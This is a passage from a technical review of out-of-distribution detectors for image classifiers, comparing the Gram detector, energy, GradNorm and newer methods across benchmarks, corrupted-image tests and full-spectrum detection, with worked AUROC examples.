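The Gram detector's results fell sharply in OpenOOD too. Using Sastry and Oore's CIFAR-10 ResNet, and with 95% of ID images accepted, it caught 99.6% of resized LSUN images and 97.6% of SVHN house numbers. OpenOOD instead reports AUROC, with a far-OOD average of 71.73%. The change of measure can't account for the fall, because catching 97.6% of OOD images at that threshold guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.976, or 92.7%.

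Resizing can leave visible artefacts in the images used in older tests. If a program shrinks a photograph by keeping a few scattered pixels and discarding the rest, edges become jagged and fine textures turn into false patterns. A detector can then flag the image without responding to the scene. Zhang and colleagues left out the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because their obvious artefacts make detection trivial. The Gram detector is especially likely to benefit from such artefacts because it draws much of its signal from early layers.

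Sastry and Oore's results give a rough estimate of this benefit. On the same CIFAR-10 ResNet, the detector caught 89.8% of cropped LSUN images, about ten points fewer than with the resized ones. The estimate is rough because cropping also changes what the image shows. But even 89.8% implies an AUROC of at least 85.3%, so removing the artefacts doesn't bring the original results down to OpenOOD's level.

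The near-OOD results are stronger evidence that something besides resizing is involved. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same source, so resizing shouldn't help distinguish them. Sastry and Oore reported an AUROC of 79.0% for this pair, while OpenOOD's average for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet is 58.66%. For both figures to hold on the same network, the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet would have to be about 38%.

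The pytorch-ood version of the detector is partly based on OpenOOD's code and departs from the original method in several ways, so differences in code are a plausible cause. The new OOD sets may also be harder for the method, since Sastry and Oore's main tests didn't include Textures or Places365. To separate these causes, someone could run the original code on OpenOOD's networks with both badly and properly resized LSUN images.

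### Why does the Gram detector do so well on industrial images?

The Gram detector performs best of the 22 post-hoc methods that *ICONIC-444* compares on photographs from a prototype industrial sorting machine. Objects slide down a chute and fall past a camera, with white lights in front and a blue light behind. The dataset has 444 classes; 387 are foods and the rest are things like glass, stones and coins.

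The paper uses four classification tasks: 7 classes of almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 foods. Each task has a ResNet-18 and a small transformer, both trained with three seeds, which makes 24 classifiers with average accuracies between 93% and 96%. Near-OOD images show other foods, and far-OOD images show non-food objects from the same machine. "Extreme" OOD images come from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures, and the synthetic ones include noise, stripes and plain colours. The table shows average AUROCs.

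| OOD group | MSP | Energy | GradNorm | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 79.90% | 77.59% | 69.71% | 88.13% |
| Far | 85.90% | 84.65% | 73.69% | 94.03% |
| Extreme | 81.02% | 69.26% | 63.75% | 99.99% |
| Synthetic | 77.65% | 69.28% | 61.34% | 99.88% |

The Gram detector came first in all four groups. None of the scores in the table has a setting to tune, so none gained an advantage from validation images. Energy and GradNorm did worse on photographs of landscapes and animals than on unfamiliar foods, even though the landscapes and animals look nothing like the training images.

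The averages for energy and GradNorm also don't show that both scores sometimes ranked images the wrong way round. GradNorm's AUROC on the extreme group averaged 63.75%, with a standard deviation of 38.58 points. If every result had been between 50% and 100%, the standard deviation could have been at most about 23 points with that average. Some results must therefore have been below 50%, meaning that the score tended to rank ordinary photographs as more familiar than food from the sorting machine. The same calculation shows that energy also fell below 50% in some results for this group. The Gram detector's standard deviation was 0.01 points.

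Even the Gram detector isn't reliable enough for a sorting machine. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of good food, it also accepts 35.74% of near-OOD objects. When the threshold is set to accept 99%, that rises to 54.59%. On the almond task, it accepts 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, along with most blanched peanuts, which are a more understandable mistake.

*ICONIC-444* suggests that its dataset's uniform lighting and background help methods that compare an image's features with those of the training images. Pixel brightness varies less than in ImageNet, with a mean variance of 0.154 against 0.226. The classes are also better separated, with a ratio of between-class distance to within-class spread of 3.67, against 1.31 for ImageNet. These ratios come from the penultimate layers of different networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, so they don't isolate the effect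 of the images. They also don't describe the earlier layers, which the Gram detector uses too.

Uniform images could also help this detector more directly. If every training image has the same background and lighting, many channels stay within narrow ranges, and even a small difference takes an image outside them. For the extreme group, the background alone could be enough to flag an image, because no ordinary photograph has that blue backlight. The near-perfect result there is therefore weak evidence that the detector recognises unfamiliar objects.

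The background can't explain the near-OOD and far-OOD results as easily, because those images come from the same machine. Lighting can still make some far-OOD images easier to identify, since it is set up for food and can cause glare or overexposure on glass. Near-OOD foods have fewer such clues, yet the Gram detector still performs best on them, with 88.13% against 86.50% for the next best method. Uniform conditions may help by making differences between objects easier to detect, rather than by revealing which images are OOD.

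In the same paper, a ResNet-18 trained on almond images with the objects masked out reached only 18.81% accuracy, close to the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven classes. The background is therefore little help in identifying the almond class, but this result doesn't show whether the background helps separate ID images from OOD ones. A better way to test the explanation would be to photograph the same foods against varied backgrounds and check whether the Gram detector still leads.

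*ICONIC-444* also uses a modified implementation of the Gram detector, so its results aren't directly comparable with OpenOOD's. The code could account for some of the improvement from 61.70% on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K to 88.13% in *ICONIC-444*.

**Pre-trained networks.** The paper also tests six of the methods, including Gram but not energy or GradNorm, on larger or newer networks for the almond task. It tests one of these networks, a small convolutional network called ConvNeXt-P, both trained from scratch and pre-trained on ImageNet, which allows a direct comparison. The results below include ViM, a method that combines features and logits.

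| ConvNeXt-P | Gram FPR95 | Gram AUROC | ViM FPR95 | ViM AUROC | MSP FPR95 | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 14.36% | 96.53% | 51.29% | 77.47% | 85.15% | 66.58% |
| Pre-trained | 19.41% | 96.78% | 17.48% | 96.40% | 49.39% | 91.23% |

Pre-training made the Gram detector's average FPR95 worse but left its AUROC almost unchanged. The increase in FPR95 was mostly in the far-OOD group, where it rose from 22.44% to 40.16% while AUROC fell by less than a point. A few more unusual scores among the almonds could explain this by moving the FPR95 threshold.

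The other methods improved greatly, and ViM overtook Gram on FPR95. The Gram detector still had the best average on both measures with two pre-trained vision transformers, so pre-training doesn't always eliminate its lead. Part of the other methods' improvement may also be misleading, because the extreme group includes ImageNet test images, which resemble the pre-training images.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

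A detector fitted on OOD images can learn clues to where an image came from, such as artefacts, crops and blue backgrounds, and so appear to recognise unfamiliar images in general. Lee and Kang measured how much this inflates reported results.

They compared two ways of testing a detector. In the usual test, they fitted it on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. In the stricter test, they kept the same test half but fitted the detector on the other OOD datasets. Both tests used the same ID images and test images, so the drop in AUROC, which they call the inflation, measures how much the detector had gained from seeing that dataset.

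The experiments used 11 pretrained ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained with three seeds. Lee and Kang designed VarRatio as a baseline that isn't fitted to OOD data. It compares an input's distance to the nearest class mean with how much its distances to all the class means vary. The table shows average AUROCs for the usual test, then for the stricter one.

| What was fitted on OOD images | ImageNet | Inflation | CIFAR-100 | Inflation |
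|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% → 89.13% | 0.00 | 80.84% → 80.84% | 0.00 |
| One constant, chosen on the tested dataset | 89.91% → 89.39% | 0.52 | 82.28% → 80.75% | 1.53 |
| Linear combination of 13 summary scores | 92.09% → 90.15% | 1.94 | 85.23% → 80.42% | 4.80 |
| Linear score on the whole feature vector | 98.91% → 91.65% | 7.26 | 94.51% → 74.70% | 19.82 |
| Neural network on the whole feature vector | 99.08% → 91.41% | 7.68 | 94.21% → 74.54% | 19.67 |

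On CIFAR-100, the linear score on the whole feature vector appears to beat VarRatio by almost 14 points, but on an unseen dataset it does 6 points worse. The difference is even larger in FPR95. On ImageNet, the same fit appears to let through 4.98% of OOD images, but lets through 35.32% when the dataset is new.

Ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples, can't explain this, because even the usual test uses images the detector hasn't seen. The number of fitted parameters also has little effect. Lee and Kang increased it from 13 to about 540,000 while using the same 13 summary scores, and the inflation on ImageNet rose only from 1.94 to 3.55 points.

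Information about which classes an image resembles matters more. Suppose a network places many house numbers close to one particular CIFAR-100 class. A detector can learn that images near this class are usually OOD, which works on the remaining house numbers but not on textures. Lee and Kang tested this by giving a linear detector each image's distances to all the class averages, either in a fixed class order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same distances but removes the information about which class each belongs to. It reduced the inflation on all 17 networks, from 8.33 to 3.11 points on ImageNet and from 16.83 to 6.83 on CIFAR-100.

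A little geometry explains the pattern. Let Δ be the vector from the average ID image to the average image of one OOD dataset, measured in the detector's input space and scaled by how widely the inputs spread in each direction. A linear detector fitted on that dataset points along Δ. One fitted on other datasets points along their average displacement instead, at an angle θ to Δ, so it captures only part of the separation. The loss is

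loss of separation = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

For example, if the two groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a separation of 2 gives an AUROC of 92%. A cosine of 0.9 reduces the separation to 1.8 and the AUROC to 90%, while a cosine of 0.4 reduces them to 0.8 and 71%. Lee and Kang measured average cosines of 0.910 for inputs that hide the class and 0.418 for inputs that reveal it. Across 274 combinations of input and ImageNet network, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

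Fitting the detector on more datasets reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. With the unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, the inflation fell from 25.93 points with one other dataset to 16.83 with five.

Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset caused almost no inflation, averaging −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. This check isn't completely independent, because that dataset is also one of the test sets in each benchmark, but it gives little reason to worry about ordinary tuning of one setting.

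The standard energy score, GradNorm and the Gram detector are not fitted on OOD images, so such fitting can't inflate their results, although an artefact can still make a test set easy for them. Lee and AlRegib trained their gradient detector on OOD images, so its near-perfect results may not carry over to images from a new source.

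## How well do these scores detect corrupted images?

In the experiments below, clean test images count as in-distribution (ID) and the detector must flag corrupted copies of them. Both groups show the same subjects, so the detector has to respond to the corruption or its effect on the network, rather than to new classes.

### Few direct results for GradNorm and the Gram detector

A search of arXiv found no AUROC for GradNorm or the Gram detector on detecting corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C or ImageNet-C, although some results may exist. The energy score's results can't be used in their place, because GradNorm also depends on the feature norm and the Gram detector uses early layers that the energy score doesn't use directly.

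The closest test of the Gram detector is in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), which uses an adapted version as a baseline for detecting corrupted images. The images are photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, corrupted at five levels of severity. The adapted version takes its features from object detectors, which locate many objects in one image, so the results wouldn't show how well the original method works on a classifier.

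For gradient-based scores, the closest results come from Lee and AlRegib, whose detector was near-perfect on CIFAR-10-C but had trained on corrupted images. Lee, Lehman and colleagues later tested their gradient detector on all 19 corruption types at five severities. It beat the method they compared it with in all 95 cases, but they noted that many of the scores were too close to 100% for the comparison to show much.

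Lee and AlRegib's results on CURE-TSR, a set of traffic-sign images with simulated damage, are more informative. The table shows AUROCs at three of the five severities.

| Damage to traffic signs | Method | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gradients | 50.20% | 81.20% | 94.81% |
| Noise | Mahalanobis | 25.46% | 47.32% | 83.14% |
| Dirty lens | Gradients | 51.21% | 82.10% | 98.70% |
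| Dirty lens | Mahalanobis | 29.78% | 46.60% | 98.50% |
| Haze | Gradients | 95.83% | 99.95% | 99.88% |
| Haze | Mahalanobis | 66.51% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

With mild noise or a slightly dirty lens, the gradient detector did no better than guessing, even though it had trained on corrupted signs. The near-perfect CIFAR-10-C results therefore don't show that gradients can reveal mild corruption in general. Those results could come from a consistent trace left by the software that created the corrupted files, but neither paper tests this.

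### The energy score on CIFAR-10-C

Kozyra and Reinert give detailed results for the energy score in the *TASTE* paper. Their classifier is a ResNet-18 that they took from ImageNet training and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. They compared clean CIFAR-10 images with four groups:

- CIFAR-10-C, with 19 corruption types.
- CIFAR-10-P, which mixes noise and blur with geometric changes such as rotations and shifts.
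- Five ordinary OOD sets: SVHN, LSUN, iSUN, Textures and Places365.
- Adversarial images, in which an algorithm has changed the pixels slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer.

TASTE, the paper's own score, combines the direction in pixel space that would make the image more typical of the training data, as estimated by a separate generative model, with the direction that would most increase the predicted class's probability. The score is the dot product of these two directions plus a term for the curvature of that probability. It should average zero on training data and move away from zero when a shift affects the classifier.

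| Score | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-P | Ordinary OOD sets | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.2% | 59.8% | 80.3% | 35.8% |
| ODIN | 55.0% | 54.8% | 76.4% | 49.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 58.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 61.5% | 59.6% | 82.9% | 46.5% |
| Energy | 62.6% | 61.1% | 85.2% | 35.5% |
| TASTE | 61.9% | 59.5% | 76.5% | 61.4% |
| Generative model's gradient alone | 63.6% | 57.9% | 44.5% | 53.4% |

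Energy has the best AUROC on the ordinary OOD sets, but on CIFAR-10-C its AUROC is only about 13 points above random guessing. Its FPR95 there is 89.0%, compared with 95% for guessing.

The last row comes from an ablation that ignores the classifier and uses only the size of the generative model's gradient. This version is substantially worse than TASTE on three of the groups, though Kozyra and Reinert say this of all of them. On CIFAR-10-C it has the highest AUROC in the table, and its FPR95 of 78.7% is about ten points better than energy's. But it tends to rate images of new classes as more familiar than images of known classes. Detecting corrupted images and detecting new classes therefore seem to need different information, and the classifier's outputs contain more of what is needed to detect new classes.

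A larger adversarial change to the pixels can make an image look more familiar to the energy score. Energy's AUROC was 49.0% when AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, could change each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255. It fell to 28.9% at a limit of 4 and 16.8% at a limit of 8. A larger limit lets the attack raise the wrong class's logit further, which also raises the energy score. Blur and noise aren't designed to raise a logit, so these figures show a weakness in the score but don't estimate how well it detects ordinary corruption.

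Kozyra and Reinert also report an AUROC for each corruption type, without separating the severities.

| Corruption | Energy | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 53.9% | 53.2% | 49.3% | 53.6% |
| Pixelation | 54.8% | 54.1% | 50.9% | 52.1% |
| Defocus blur | 57.6% | 58.0% | 58.6% | 56.7% |
| Shot noise | 61.0% | 59.9% | 43.7% | 59.5% |
| Fog | 63.6% | 62.2% | 68.8% | 53.5% |
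| Gaussian noise | 65.1% | 63.4% | 44.0% | 63.3% |
| Lower contrast | 72.1% | 69.5% | 80.2% | 58.4% |
| Impulse noise | 73.1% | 70.2% | 47.8% | 72.3% |

Energy stayed above 50% on all 19 corruption types, and was lowest on brightness and highest on impulse noise. This suggests that corruption usually lowered the energy score on this network, even when the corruption was noise. Noise can add activity in the early layers, but evidently that didn't raise the energy score for most images. These results come from one fine-tuned ResNet-18, and another backbone could behave differently.

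### What an average hides

ODIN responds quite strongly to some types of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, but in opposite directions, so its average AUROC is only 55.0%. Its AUROC is 80.2% for lower contrast and below 50% for seven of the 19 types, including all four kinds of noise.

An average AUROC can hide differences that matter to someone running a detector. Suppose one score has an AUROC of 90% for blur and 35% for noise, while another has 62.5% for both. Both scores average 62.5%. Pooling equal numbers of blurred and noisy images into one test set wouldn't distinguish them either, because the pooled AUROC would equal the average.

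We set a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images and assume that the scores in every group are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Score | Corruption | AUROC | Corrupted images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | Blur | 90% | 57% |
| Uneven | Noise | 35% | 1% |
| Steady | Blur | 62.5% | 12% |
| Steady | Noise | 62.5% | 12% |

The uneven score flags 29% of corrupted images overall, more than twice as many as the steady one. But it flags only 1% of noisy images, compared with 5% of clean ones, so a camera that becomes noisy would set off fewer alarms than a healthy one.

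*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) contains a more extreme real case. It tests generative image models instead of classifier scores, so its numbers don't apply to energy, but the problem with averaging is the same. One of the models is GLOW, a normalizing flow. This type of network converts an image into simple random numbers by reversible steps, which lets it compute the image's exact likelihood. The table shows how AUROC on CIFAR-10-C changes from severity 1 to severity 5, and the average over all corruption types and severities.

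| Model and score | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Lower contrast | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLOW, likelihood | 100% → 100% | 44.3% → 5.2% | 39.2% → 2.2% | 57.7% |
| GLOW, gradient size | 0.0% → 0.5% | 55.4% → 85.5% | 60.4% → 91.2% | 41.6% |
| GLOW, both combined | 100% → 100% | 48.7% → 82.0% | 49.6% → 91.0% | 69.3% |
| CovariateFlow, both combined | 99.5% → 99.8% | 50.1% → 89.4% | 55.3% → 95.9% | 74.9% |

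Likelihood detects all the noise, but the model assigns higher likelihood to blurred and low-contrast images than to clean ones because they have less texture. The gradient of the likelihood with respect to the pixels shows nearly the opposite pattern. An average of 57.7% would describe neither pattern well.

The average also depends on which corruptions the benchmark contains. GLOW's likelihood averages only 36.2% on ImageNet200-C, and the paper attributes the drop from CIFAR-10-C to a smaller proportion of noise corruptions. The same detector would average higher on a benchmark with more kinds of noise.

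The combined score treats unusual values in either direction as suspicious:

distance = |likelihood − mean| / SD + |gradient size − mean| / SD

Here "likelihood" means the log-likelihood, and the means and standard deviations (SD) come from clean training images. A blurred image with an abnormally high likelihood therefore gets a large distance too. CovariateFlow, the paper's own model, applies this distance to fine detail. It splits each image into a smoothed copy and the detail that smoothing removed, then learns what detail normally accompanies a given smoothed copy.

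A user of the energy score could likewise flag unusually high values as well as low ones, but this would help only if the corruption moved the score far enough. In the invented example, replacing the one-sided threshold with a two-sided one that still accepts 95% of clean images raises the share of noisy images flagged from 1% to 8%, but lowers the share of blurred images flagged from 57% to 44%.

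The paper defends averages by arguing that the type of corruption usually can't be predicted. That is a reasonable basis for choosing between detectors in advance. But the average weights all 19 corruption types equally, and they won't be equally likely for a particular camera. For an operator, a detector's worst result on any one type is at least as important as its average.

### Does detection get easier as severity rises?

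Several experiments support the expectation that stronger corruption is easier to detect. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) found that AUROC rose with the severity of motion blur on CIFAR-10-C.

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 corruption types at five severities on CIFAR-100-C, using VGG16, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. On clean images, VGG16 was 77.00% accurate and ViT-B/16 was 86.64% accurate.

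Their method, MACS, looks at 13 layers of VGG16 and 25 of ViT-B/16. At each layer it does three things:

1. It compresses the layer's input into a short vector, keeping the directions that the layer's weights amplify most.
2. It compares that vector with clusters found in the training data.
3. It turns the matching clusters into class probabilities, using the share of training images from each class in each cluster.

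The probabilities from all the layers form a map of how the prediction develops through the network. MACS compares this map with the average map for correctly and confidently classified training images of the predicted class. If the network predicts "leopard" but the intermediate clusters mostly contain other animals, the similarity is low. The Gram detector also checks whether intermediate activations fit the predicted class, but its deviations have no upper limit, while the MACS similarity lies between 0 and 1.

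Detection generally improved on both networks as the corruption became more severe. On ViT-B/16, MACS did better than the other methods that don't train on corrupted images. On VGG16, it matched a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector trained on corrupted images. MSP did poorly because it stayed high for both clean and corrupted images. The experiment shows that using intermediate layers can help, but Capelli and colleagues didn't test energy, GradNorm or the Gram detector, so it doesn't show whether the Gram detector's way of using those layers would help.

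The trained Mahalanobis detector is a risky reference point because its performance can depend on the data used to train it. In a separate test with new classes, Capelli and colleagues trained it on SVHN and tested it on detecting Places365 scenes. Its AUROC was 99% on VGG16 but 3% on ViT-B/16. When they trained it on Places365 scenes instead, its AUROC was 99% on both backbones.

More severe corruption isn't always easier to detect. GLOW's likelihood got steadily worse at detecting blur and contrast corruptions as severity increased, because stronger corruption moved the likelihood further in the wrong direction. Its average AUROC across all 19 corruption types stayed between 57.5% and 60.7% at every severity, so someone looking only at the averages might conclude that severity had no effect.

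Averaging over severities can be just as misleading. For traffic signs seen through a dirty lens, the Mahalanobis AUROCs from severity 1 to 5 were 29.78%, 29.28%, 46.60%, 73.36% and 98.50%. The detector tends to rank signs in the wrong order when the damage is mild and is nearly perfect when it is severe, but a reader who saw only the mean, 55.5%, would think detection was weak throughout. Reporting results for each corruption type at each severity, with clean images as the reference, would avoid both problems.

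### Sensor faults, fog and damaged video

The energy score did much better on CIFAR-100-R, a newer benchmark with different kinds of damage. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) created it in *Halt the Hallucination* by altering the CIFAR-100 test set in three ways. "Sensor failure" adds dead pixels and stripes, "environmental" combines the effects of dense fog and low exposure, and "transmission" combines heavy compression with patches of random noise. The benchmark has no severity levels.

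Cascaded Early Rejection (CER) is a detector that can reject an image before it has passed through the whole network. It was tested on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Sensor failure, AUROC / FPR95 | Environmental, AUROC / FPR95 | Transmission, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.52% / 61.78% | 78.08% / 81.20% | 76.26% / 84.40% |
| Energy | 92.72% / 40.13% | 88.89% / 66.76% | 83.10% / 78.45% |
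| Nearest-neighbour distance | 93.16% / 41.74% | 89.07% / 72.72% | 87.62% / 66.88% |
| PALM | 95.57% / 25.60% | 97.87% / 8.13% | 88.47% / 61.25% |
| CER | 99.22% / 3.30% | 97.29% / 5.82% | 91.50% / 28.25% |

With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, the energy score accepts 40.13% of images with sensor faults and CER accepts 3.30%. CER has the best results throughout, except that PALM has a slightly higher AUROC on environmental damage.

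CER's first check measures sharp local changes in the network's earliest feature maps with a Laplacian filter, which compares each position with its neighbours. Where every value is 0.5, a common version of the filter gives zero. If one position drops to 0, the filter's absolute output is 2 there and 0.5 at each of the four adjacent positions. CER averages these absolute values over each map, takes logarithms and keeps only the most active channels, so that the rest don't hide a fault visible in only a few. It rejects the image if the result falls outside the range for familiar images.

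An image that passes goes on to a second check at a deeper layer. This is an energy score that ignores the length of the feature vector:

energy score = log Σⱼ exp(κⱼ cos θⱼ)

Here θⱼ is the angle between the image's features and the average direction for class j, and κⱼ is a scaling constant for that class. Peng and colleagues argue that noise and sharp edges can produce long feature vectors in intermediate layers, which lead to high ordinary energy scores even when the image doesn't resemble any known class. They don't report feature lengths for the corrupted images, so the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

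The two checks account for only part of the gap between 40.13% and 3.30%. CER's main results appear to come from a network trained with PALM, a method that organises each class around several prototypes. Peng and colleagues report that adding CER to PALM improves AUROC by 1.39% and FPR95 by 31.98% on ordinary OOD sets. Applying those percentages to PALM's results gives exactly the 93.97% and 22.84% that they report for their own method. PALM alone lowers FPR95 under sensor failure to 25.60%, so the drop from 25.60% to 3.30% is a fairer measure of what the two checks add. That drop is still large, but the same researchers designed both the benchmark and the first check, which is well suited to dead pixels and stripes.

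Energy averages 88.24% over the three kinds of damage, higher than its 81.22% on the six ordinary OOD sets in the same paper. Kozyra and Reinert found the reverse, with 62.6% on corrupted images and 85.2% on ordinary OOD sets. The two papers use different networks and training sets, and the severity of the damage also differs. CIFAR-10-C includes mild versions of every corruption, while Peng and colleagues describe their tests as extreme environments. Whether corrupted images are harder for energy to detect than new classes therefore depends on how badly the images are damaged.

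### When the classifier still gets the answer right

A slightly brightened photograph of a dog is still easy to recognise. If the classifier labels it "dog", a detector that doesn't flag it may not be making an error.

A simple calculation shows how far this could explain the low AUROCs. Imagine an ideal error detector that ranks every correctly classified image above every misclassified one and orders the images within each group at random. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on clean images and b its accuracy on corrupted ones. The clean image wins outright if its prediction is correct and the corrupted image's is wrong, and it wins half the time if both are correct or both are wrong:

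AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

In this kind of test, an ideal error detector, which catches every mistake, therefore has an AUROC of 50% plus half the fall in accuracy. If a corruption lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%, its AUROC is only 52.5%. Energy's 53.9% for brightness matches the ideal detector's score after a fall of about 8 percentage points, and Energy's 62.6% average matches its score after a fall of about 25 points.

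An AUROC for clean against corrupted images can't distinguish a poor detector of corruption from an excellent detector of the classifier's errors, so it doesn't show whether energy catches those errors. Finding out would require the classifier's accuracy for each corruption and severity, and separate scores for the images it classifies correctly and incorrectly.

There is some evidence that energy responds to changes in an image's appearance as well as to classification errors. Yang and colleagues modestly changed the appearance of an ImageNet image that energy had ranked as more familiar than over 99% of their images of new classes. After the change, it ranked above only 83.7% of them, although its label and the classifier's prediction stayed the same. With ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before computing a score, it ranked above only 61.4%. This is only one image, but it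 shows that a score can fall a long way without a new classification error.

Kozyra and Reinert tried to build a score, TASTE, without this sensitivity. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits, then moved or rotated the test digits. Moving the digits didn't change accuracy, so a score meant to track harm to the classifier should stay low, and TASTE's average was close to zero. Rotating them lowered accuracy and raised TASTE's average. A likelihood score didn't distinguish the harmless change from the harmful one.

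Capelli and colleagues' results suggest that a score that is better at detecting corrupted images can be worse at detecting incorrect answers. MACS was better than MSP at finding corrupted images, but MSP was better at separating correct from incorrect answers on clean images, with an AUROC of 87% against 83% on VGG16 and 90% against 87% on ViT-B/16.

Sometimes the user wants to know whether the image itself has changed. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* argues for detecting changed conditions whatever the later task, because in some specialised imaging systems they can indicate that the equipment is failing. A classifier that still works well when a fault first appears would be a poor way to tell whether the camera needs attention. Becker and colleagues give another reason, specific to object detection. A badly degraded image may produce no detections,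 and a system that checks only its predictions could treat the image as an empty scene.

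## Should a corrupted image be flagged at all?

Whether a detector should flag a foggy photograph of a dog depends on whether its operator wants to be alerted to fog or wants every recognisable dog labelled. Benchmarks also differ in whether they count corrupted images as ones to flag, so a score can do well on one benchmark and badly on another while giving each image the same value.

### Twelve images, three definitions

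Suppose a classifier of dogs, cats and horses receives four clean photos of dogs, four blurred ones and four of teapots. It mislabels two of the blurred dogs, marked with asterisks. Each image gets two hypothetical scores, where higher means more familiar.

| Images | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean dogs | 12, 11, 10, 9 | 12, 11, 10, 9 |
| Blurred dogs | 8*, 7, 6*, 5 | 4*, 3, 2*, 1 |
| Teapots | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8, 7, 6, 5 |

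An ordinary benchmark doesn't show how the two scores differ on the blurred dogs, because it contains only the clean dogs and the teapots, and both scores have an AUROC of 100% on those.

| What the score should separate | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean dogs from blurred dogs | 100% | 100% |
| All dogs from teapots | 100% | 50% |
| Correct predictions from wrong ones (teapots count as wrong) | 92% | 69% |

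In the last row, the six correct and six wrong predictions form 36 pairs. Score A orders 33 of them correctly and score B orders 25. Score B detects blur perfectly but is no better than guessing when blurred dogs count as familiar.

Score A looks excellent under every definition, but no single threshold suits them all. A threshold of 9 accepts the clean dogs and rejects the blurred ones, while a threshold of 5 accepts all eight. A threshold set using clean images will be near 9, so the detector will reject blurred dogs even though its AUROC for separating dogs from teapots is perfect.

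### The case for accepting every recognisable image

Yang, Zhou and Liu, who introduced full-spectrum detection, argue that existing scores rely too heavily on changes in appearance. Their most extreme example is a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Scanned digits from another collection and SVHN's house numbers also count as ID because they show the same ten classes. One of the OOD sets, notMNIST, contains letters in a style similar to the MNIST digits.

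With only MNIST as ID, every score in the comparison had an AUROC of at least 88% against these letters. When digits from the other datasets also counted as ID, the AUROC fell to 25.49% for energy and 32.54% for MSP, which means both scores usually rated an unknown letter as more in-distribution than a known digit.

Yang, Zhou and Liu then tested a score based on appearance alone. They took the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer and measured how typical these values were of the training images. These statistics describe an image's style and should carry little information about its class. On the ordinary MNIST benchmark, the score still averaged 99.78% on near-OOD images and 99.96% on far-OOD images, better than any other score they tried. With the extra digits counted as ID, these averages fell to 70.27% and 72.58%.

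A high AUROC on the ordinary MNIST benchmark doesn't show that a detector recognises new classes. This may not hold for photographs, because MNIST images are unusually uniform, which makes any change of style easy to spot.

The photographic version of the test uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Its ID group combines CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Against CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, energy averaged 65.91% and MSP 71.55%. In OpenOOD, where the ID group did not include the changed images, networks with the same architecture and nearly the same training averaged 87.58% with energy and 88.03% with MSP against the same two datasets. Although the results come from different papers, they suggest that including the changed images lowered energy's average by about 22 points and MSP's by about 16.

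Corrupting images of the new classes also changed their Energy scores. Energy's AUROC was 63.85% for clean CIFAR-100 images and 68.37% for their corrupted versions in CIFAR-100-C. The subjects were the same, so the corruption itself must have made the images score as less familiar.

A test on medical images shows why someone might want a detector to tolerate such changes. Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a classifier to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays from one source and counted chest X-rays from two other sources as ID. Energy had an AUROC of only 13.14% against CT scans, a different kind of image. A hospital using this score would have trouble rejecting CT scans without also rejecting many valid X-rays.

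### What happens on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting changed images. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call an oddly lit dog unknown. Second, if a system withholds its answer whenever the detector flags an image, flagging changed images wastes whatever ability the classifier has to classify them correctly.

Their ImageNet-1K test adds three collections to 45,000 clean ID images:

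- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from its 75 combinations of corruption and severity.
- ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons.
- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs of the ImageNet classes.

The OOD images stay the same, so any change in AUROC comes from the enlarged ID group. The paper's tables give full-spectrum results on the ResNet-50 for three post-hoc scores: MSP, GradNorm and SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. They don't include energy or the Gram detector. The OpenOOD website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, has separate full-spectrum leaderboards.

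| Score | Near-OOD, clean ID only | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, clean ID only | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 90.25% | 83.49% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 90.92% | 83.04% |

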